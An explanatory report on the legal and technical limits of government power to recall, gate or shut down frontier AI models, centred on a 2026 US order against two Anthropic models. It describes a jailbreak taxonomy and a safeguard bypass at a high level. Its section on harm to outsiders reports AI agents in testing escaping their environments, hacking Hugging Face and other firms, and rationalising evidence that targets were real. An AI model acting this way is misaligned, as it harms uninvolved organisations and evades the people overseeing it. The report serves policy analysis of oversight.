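# Can governments recall, gate or control frontier AI models? The legal, engineering and technical limits

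## How a frontier model reaches its users, and where a government can step in

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the best known of them, and most people meet them in a chat window or inside some other company's software. A model that helps a bank find the holes in its own systems could also help a thief find them first. Governments have therefore begun to want a say in when such models come out and who may use them. In June 2026 an export-control order from the United States government led Anthropic to switch off two models that it had launched three days earlier. (Export controls are rules that require a licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons.)

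Whether governments can reliably recall, gate or control a frontier AI model is partly a legal question and partly an engineering one. Both answers depend on where the model is stored and who runs it.

### Weights, and who holds them

A developer trains a model by running training code over a very large amount of data on specialised chips. This produces the model weights, which *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes as billions of numerical parameters that store in compressed form what the model has learned. The code fixes the model's structure, but the weights largely determine what it knows and how well it performs. To answer a question, a computer feeds the user's text through that structure, using the weights at every step, and produces an output. Engineers call this process inference.

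A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model. Someone who sends questions to the model over the internet and reads the answers never has access to the file.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on servers it controls, and the weights stay there. Users reach the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can log it, refuse it, or close the account that sent it.

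Many businesses prefer to buy from a cloud company with which they already have a contract, but the cloud company does not always run the model. Amazon sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the model provider's software and places it in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The provider cannot access those accounts, the logs or the customers' prompts. Amazon's customers can also buy Claude models through a service that Anthropic runs, while Amazon handles login and billing, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains. Microsoft's customers pay through its marketplace, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service, using Microsoft's machines for some models and Anthropic's own for the rest, including its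 most capable ones.

A single model can be in several of these places at once. Google Cloud customers can get Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model in late 2026, in one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Where a partner operates the platform, it also decides when to retire an old model, and Anthropic warns customers that the partner's date may differ from its own. Anyone who wants to stop a model therefore needs to know who operates the machines, which the name on the invoice doesn't reliably show.

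A developer can also make a model open-weight by publishing its weights, so that anyone can download, copy and run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that allows commercial use and modification. Meta attached more conditions to its Llama models, requiring a separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbidding certain uses. However, the models still run for anyone who ignores these terms. Nobel and colleagues point out that once weights are public, the developer can no longer patch the copies or enforce safeguards on them. Cloud companies often host open-weight models too, so the same model may be available as a supervised service and also run privately on someone's own computer.

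### Safeguards and the people exempt from them

A hosted model runs with other software around it. Two systems with identical weights can behave very differently because their filters and permissions differ. The safety classifier is among the most important of these controls. It is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic switched off in June, is an example. At its launch, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice of the switch. Anthropic also trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and it keeps 30 days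 of traffic so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests.

A classifier has to decide whether to block ambiguous requests. A request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful, but a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the programmer who has to fix them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin improves safety but annoys more legitimate users.

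A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, usually by phrasing the request in some unusual way. Jailbreaks differ enormously in what they unlock, and Anthropic sorts them accordingly:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request lies within the safety margin or only a little beyond it, so little harm is likely to follow.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A trick that produced a working attack on one kind of program, and failed on everything else, would belong here.
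- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, such as offensive hacking in general.

Readers therefore learn almost nothing from news that someone has "jailbroken" a model unless they know which of these types of jailbreak it was. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all of them.

Safeguards that stop criminals also hinder defenders and researchers who need the same capabilities for legitimate work. Developers therefore run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, the other model in the June order, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers under the name Project Glasswing. It also planned a programme for biologists, who would get the model with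 the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. One set of weights can thus become several products that differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them.

Developers disagree about how many users should have access to restricted models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's rollout of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations with OpenAI's wider scheme, which has several tiers and requires more verification at each. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for one of OpenAI's programmes, asks for additional identification and a description of the applicant's professional use. OpenAI concedes in the form that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

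### Four things a government might order

Public discussion tends to run together several interventions that differ in what they demand. It helps to keep four of them apart.

An access gate limits who can use a model or what they can use it for. Microsoft, for example, sells Claude models only to customers with a paid subscription and a billing account in a country where Anthropic offers the models. A safety classifier is also a gate, one that limits use according to what the customer asks for.

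In a staged release, a developer launches a model to selected users first and to the public later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders, and in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the public. While access is limited, a staged release looks just like an access gate, but the developer plans to open access to the public, either on a set date or when some condition is met.

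A recall withdraws a model already in use. In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the idea of "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak. The directive barred foreign nationals, which is an access gate. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* (2026) notes that it did not demand a general public shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer, which turned the access gate into a recall.

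A shutdown goes further than a recall because it stops the model from running for anyone, including the developer's own staff. If a company uses a new model only for internal research, it has no customers to recall the model from, but a government could still order the company to turn the model off.

Recalling a hosted model means switching off a service. The provider stops answering requests for that model, and so does each cloud partner that runs a copy. The word "recall" can mislead here because it comes from physical products, and users of a hosted model have nothing to bring in, unlike car owners. The weights stay where they were, so the provider can also switch the service back on. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, it began with its own platforms and still had to restore the model separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

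The comparison to cars fits downloaded weights better, except that the developer has no register of who holds them and every holder can make more copies. A recall would require finding the copies on company servers and private disks, and some holders will have renamed the file or altered the model by further training. Taking down the original download page would stop new downloads from that page but leave existing copies in place.

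### Whom an order can address, and when

A government that wants to control a model must direct its order at a particular company or person. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, identify seven kinds of actor involved in turning silicon chips into a finished product, from chip designers to end users, and note that one company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells applications built on them. Chipmakers and data suppliers mostly affect whether a model can be built. Once it exists, a government can direct orders at the developer, the cloud host, the reseller and the user.

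The obvious recipient of a government order is the developer, since it has the weights, designs the safeguards and knows its direct customers. The order can be narrow. For example, it might require only a new classifier for one kind of request, or the removal of one group of accounts.

The cloud host controls the machines that run the model. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a cloud company can revoke access in real time, much as a bank freezes an account, whereas restrictions on chip sales take time to have an effect. The largest cloud companies are also headquartered in the United States, which gives American officials more room to act than they have over a chip supply chain spread across several allied countries. In some cases, an order may depend on the host to carry it out. On Bedrock, the developer cannot access the accounts that hold its own model, so Amazon would presumably have to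 switch the model off, whether the government ordered Amazon to do so directly or Anthropic passed the order on.

Some users reach a model through a reseller, which either sells plain access to it or builds it into a product, such as a coding tool or a customer-service assistant. The developer sees the reseller's account but may know little about the people using it. A government order aimed at a particular group of people would therefore have to pass through the reseller, which would need to know who its customers are. OpenAI and Microsoft both limit resale in some cases. OpenAI forbids customers in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to extend that access to outside users or to products that face their own customers. Microsoft does not support purchases of Claude through its Cloud Solution Provider subscriptions, which partner firms resell.

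The user is the last point where a government can step in. It can forbid a person to use a model or send it abroad and, if the weights are open, order that person to delete a copy. The user of a hosted model has only an account, which someone else can close, but once weights have been downloaded, the user may be the only party the government can still give orders to.

An order affects these parties differently before and after release. Before release, only the developer and perhaps a few outside testers have the model, and a government can ask to examine it or ask for stronger safeguards or a delay. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can run their own tests before a broad launch. After release, customers have built the model into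 their work, and any order interrupts some of that work.

Internal use is easier to overlook. A developer's staff can work with a model for months before its public release and keep using it after a recall. Government orders can cover internal use too, as the June directive did by including Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals.

The table shows what each kind of order would require for each way of deploying a model. It does not assess the chances of success.

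| Order | Developer hosts the model | Cloud partner hosts the model | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access gate | The developer checks each user or request and turns away those the order excludes. | Whoever operates the service makes the same check, and resellers make it for their own customers. | Only permitted people obtain the file, and none of them passes it on. |
| Staged release | The developer serves a first group and keeps everyone else waiting. | The partner offers the model to that group only, or lists it later. | The developer keeps the weights private through the early stages and publishes them last. |
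| Recall | The developer stops serving the model to its users. | Every partner with a running copy stops serving it too. | Someone finds each copy, altered ones included, and gets the holder to delete it. |
| Shutdown | The developer stops the model everywhere, including for its own staff. | The partner and the developer both stop every copy they run. | Every holder of a copy stops running it. |

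## What the United States government did in 2026

### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

The second Trump administration began by removing federal demands on AI developers. On its first day, January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety. An action plan that July called for cutting regulation, and in December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. But by May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

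Axios attributed the turn largely to a new class of models that could find software security flaws quickly and precisely. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April over safety concerns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive to these concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute.

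The government took a modest first formal step on May 5, when the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements with the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. These earlier agreements did not provide for publishing the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and did not include every frontier developer.

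An executive order was meant to follow on May 21. The day before, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a draft in two parts. One dealt with cyber defence at the Pentagon, hospitals and banks. The other set up several layers of government review, first to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models" and then to assess those models before public release.

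Several companies had planned to send executives to the Oval Office for the event, but Trump cancelled it because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The cancellation came after David Sacks got involved. Sacks had been Trump's AI adviser before moving to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump was not keen on the draft either.

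Trump signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. Tech Policy Press compared the two texts and found that the government's time to examine a model had been cut from 90 days to 30. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing, so that promise was not a concession won in the two weeks before the signing.

### Executive Order 14409

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computers. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritize cyber defence and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Section 3 addresses frontier models and gave the responsible agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build two things.

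The first was a classified benchmarking process that officials would use to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that designation after consulting other officials. Since the threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone, the order would apparently not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

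The second was a voluntary framework, designed with the developers, under which a company could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access.

The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. This amounts to a staged release in which the government would see a model first, followed by partners it helps choose. The order sets no date for release to the public.

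Section 3(c) limits all this by providing that nothing in the section lets the government make developers obtain a licence, clearance or permit before they build a new AI model or release it. But the disclaimer applies only to powers that section 3 itself might seem to create. Section 5 of the order preserves the authority that other laws already give each department. The Commerce Department therefore had the same power over exports after June 2 as before, and used it ten days later.

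In July, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote that the order's voluntary scheme would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relied on existing budgets, that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers, and that some of the order's tasks resembled those in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded.

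On June 5 Trump issued a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff. The government thus wanted both to use these models and to have a say in who else could use them.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The US government had expected both releases. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

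The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards should have blocked.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter that imposed export controls on both models. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. Whether export law covers a model that people only use over the internet is a separate question.

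In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. It advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of a model's users.

Two weeks of negotiation followed, during which the administration was divided. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, held technical meetings in Washington while his clash with Bessent over the response to AI grew worse, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Axios. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department controlled the export restrictions.

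The government first relaxed its restrictions on June 26, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In a letter to the company, Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the security of models. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the one with more. The government did not fully explain this sequence in public, but officials can check a short list of known American organisations, which they cannot do with the general public.

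On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. It dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published its own list of commitments on the same day. Besides the early access for government testers described above, it promised to:

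- notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them;
- show the government its reports on threats before publishing them;
- set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing;
- work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

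It is unclear whether this list matches the conditions Commerce had in mind. Anthropic presents the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and never describes them as conditions for getting its models back.

Anthropic also added a new safety classifier to the product, which it trained with the government's involvement. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

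Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. At first, subscribers on most paid plans could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. Mythos 5 remained more restricted, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which additional American and foreign partners could have access to it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a "fragile truce".

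### Two accounts of the trigger

Anthropic has given two slightly different accounts of what prompted the order. On June 12 it wrote that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

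By June 30, Anthropic had spent two weeks going over the evidence with the government and Amazon. In its later account, it named Amazon's researchers as the source and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, which its first account had left out. Anthropic still held that the technique exposed nothing unique to its strongest models, and it reported that weaker models had reproduced the results. But demonstrating an exploit goes a little further than fixing flaws, and an official who first read about it in June might reasonably have been alarmed.

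The administration said much less publicly. It invoked national security, but the letter did not explain the concern. In early August five Democratic senators were still asking the White House to justify the restrictions on Anthropic, as Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The administration's view therefore has to be inferred mostly from its actions. It treated the report as urgent enough for an order with immediate effect, and it kept Fable 5 offline until Anthropic had built a new classifier and made commitments.

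Neither Anthropic nor the government disputes that a bypass existed, and Anthropic chose to block it while calling it a borderline case. They disagree about how serious it was. The government acted as though the bypass was enough to justify a recall. Anthropic objected that it was too narrow for that, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

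Anthropic's account of what ended the dispute also differs in emphasis from Lutnick's letter of June 26. Anthropic gives most space to the technical review, and adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's opinion accurately, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government ordered the restriction. In his letter, Lutnick instead stressed cooperation on future security assessments. The review and the cooperation could both have mattered, and it is hard to say which mattered more without the text of the June 30 letter.

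### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Anthropic got permission to bring back part of Mythos 5, news emerged that the administration had also intervened at OpenAI. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had asked the company to stagger the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. According to The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026), they did so because GPT-5.6 had cyber capabilities similar to Mythos's.

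OpenAI agreed to share the model at first with a small group of partners, and it accepted this restriction as a route to an eventual public launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". This quotation is second-hand. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relayed it from a report in The Information.

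The government issued a legal order to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI. Delaying GPT-5.6 interrupted nobody's work because the public did not yet have it, whereas Fable 5 was already in use. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which must have made the request harder to refuse. However, nothing on the record shows that officials threatened OpenAI with a similar order.

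The arrangement went further than Executive Order 14409 in one respect. The order describes developers and the government selecting trusted partners together. If Altman's account is accurate, officials could decide on each customer separately, and were doing so five weeks before the deadline for the framework that was supposed to set the terms.

The restriction ended in early July, when the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for wider release. By then it was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Press reports in July described the White House as choosing who got early access to new models, and the White House replied that it does not approve releases.

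The reply and the reports can both be true in a narrow sense, because deciding who gets a model first is different from deciding whether it can be released at all. For GPT-5.6 the difference was small, since OpenAI was waiting for the limited stage to go well before releasing the model to the public, and officials reportedly chose the customers for that stage.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the official would not describe the contents. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official acknowledged this, but said the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because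 it was unclassified.

On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the proposed arrangement. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies accepted the arrangement, although Gao reports that participants were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details.

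The officials showed the companies the document but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that, a month later, participants were relying mostly on memory. Everything known about the framework therefore comes from people who read it once, or from people they briefed.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework, drawn from several sources. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the terms limit which employees can access the model, require it to be stored in a high-security environment, and require detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies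 take part in the review, and no single office runs it. At the meeting, the administration encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. Reviewers would then see nearly the same model as the public, but developers would have less time to fix any problems the review found.

The definition leaves out open-weight models, and the framework explicitly provides that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption may not be permanent, because officials told the companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

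Some of the most advanced open models come from China, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for them. It depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and another source thought that China had no interest in that. The exemption therefore probably changes little for Chinese models. It may matter more for American developers that publish their models' weights, since they might well have agreed to a review if the framework had invited them to submit their models.

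The list of trusted partners was also not public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would be on it. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not answer. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the meeting may decide not to volunteer for the review if they do not know what it involves. The officials who refused to publish the framework told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote it.

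The five senators wrote just before the meeting. Besides asking about Anthropic, they wanted to know what standards the White House uses to evaluate models, and they asked it to work with Congress to set a public federal framework in law. Responsibility inside the administration remained divided. Gao reports that Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together and the White House had put nobody in sole charge of dealing with AI companies.

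In September, companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models, or exactly which models counted, people familiar with the process told Axios. One source said the government assumes a company knows when it is making a new frontier model. The framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents in which an advanced model causes harm before its release. That gap had become conspicuous after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A White House official responded that work with industry on implementation was continuing. The framework's text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

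By that time OpenAI had begun to release a still stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in phases, starting on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Even after GPT-5.6, a phased launch by itself is not evidence of a federal request, because OpenAI had offered some of its cyber tools in stages before the administration asked it to.

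On September 29 the White House issued another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), along with an accord with the AI industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

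## The case for a government power to stop or stage a release

The White House's cooperative approach depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. Some people would back it by giving the government legal power to stop a frontier model's release or withdraw the model afterwards. These supporters, whose proposals differ more than their reasons, include the chief executive of the company that lost two models to an order in June, defenders of that order, a campaigner who distrusts any rules that come from industry, and two members of Congress from opposite parties.

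### Who wants the power

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so binding rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit the power to those four risks and wants protection against political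 favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic (2026) filled in the details in a legislative framework that came out with the essay. In its main option, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer did not complete and publish the required tests and reports;
- the outside evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
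- the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the model's safeguards running.

The remedies escalate from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, to limits on models already in use. Legislators could restrict the agency by making it sue for a remedy instead of imposing one, forbidding it to act on its own estimate of the risk, and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. Under those rules, an agency could hardly have pulled Fable 5 because of one partner's report.

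Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would revive the charge that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework partly answers this charge, since it covers only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Start-ups would be exempt, but Anthropic would be covered along with its largest rivals.

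The administration's defence of its June order is narrower. David Sacks gave the fullest public version on X on June 13, based on conversations with people inside and outside the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then acted "reluctantly". Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

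A person close to Anthropic gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Without a record of the calls, it is impossible to say who is right. Both accounts agree that officials asked before they ordered, which is roughly what one would expect of a government that wants the power but would rather not use it. Still, Sacks's defence rests on how one company behaved on one Friday, and it offers no standard against which another company could check its own model.

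Connor Leahy, the US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks companies should have no part in making the rules. "In every sport, you have to separate the referee from the team players," he said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. By that reasoning, a framework drafted at Anthropic is suspect whatever it contains. Leahy would give the authority to the government despite its current limitations. He also wants to go further than Amodei's near-term plan, because he sees a shutdown power as a first step towards preventing human extinction by superintelligent AI.

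Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 that would require developers to keep a working means of slowing or shutting down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions, and that no law requires developers to be able to intervene when those actions go wrong. The release also objects that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. It cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, although those voters may disagree about who should control it.

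### Harm to people outside the company

All of these positions rely on the argument that a developer does not bear all the harm its release can cause. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital, the damage falls on the hospital and its patients, who had no say in whether the model was released. When deciding whether to release a model, the developer sees its own revenue and legal exposure much more clearly than the losses of strangers. Economists call such a loss an externality, and externalities are the usual reason for regulating pollution.

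For frontier AI, this was largely a forecast until July 2026, when agents running on two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off the safeguards used in its customers' versions. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were focused on solving the test and went looking for the answers in Hugging Face's database. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a stronger research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

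The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* quotes a Hugging Face statement that the intrusion lasted "roughly two and a half days". Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity, and the company announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI noticed something suspicious on its side only on July 19 and connected it to the attack a day later. It had missed earlier chances, including on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could go on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

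Other organisations then checked their own records, and several disclosed incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute said it had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A day later Meta disclosed a case in which an outside tester had mistakenly left one of its models connected to the internet, as The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported. Google had known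 since July of three similar cases involving its Gemini models, and made them public in September after the Wall Street Journal asked. According to Willison (2026), Google explained that the models had stopped once they recognised a real company's systems, and had done no harm.

The causes differed. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them, while Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access but used a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic at first called its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model's aims match its developer's. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged two alignment problems as well. The models had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

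After these incidents, it is hard to argue that only a developer and its willing customers bear the risks of a frontier model. But the incidents are weaker evidence for a power over release. They happened during testing, mostly with safeguards deliberately reduced, and a ban on public launches would not have prevented any of them. Compulsory testing might even lead to more incidents, since it means more tests. Anthropic's framework accounts for this risk by requiring outside evaluators to have security that matches their level of access to the model. MINT Research points out that the Lieu-Moran bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so the Hugging Face breach would not necessarily trigger the powers it inspired.

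### The pressure to ship

A developer that knew the risks and weighed them fairly might need no supervision. The case for a government power therefore also depends on the claim that companies earn money by releasing models and lose ground to rivals by waiting. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic said in Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that more senior employees are more worried.

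Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported more such testimony on November 24. More than two dozen sources described internal models far stronger than anything on sale that had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't show what share of either company agrees with them. But they know the models better than any outsider, and they are speaking against their employers' commercial interest and quite possibly their own.

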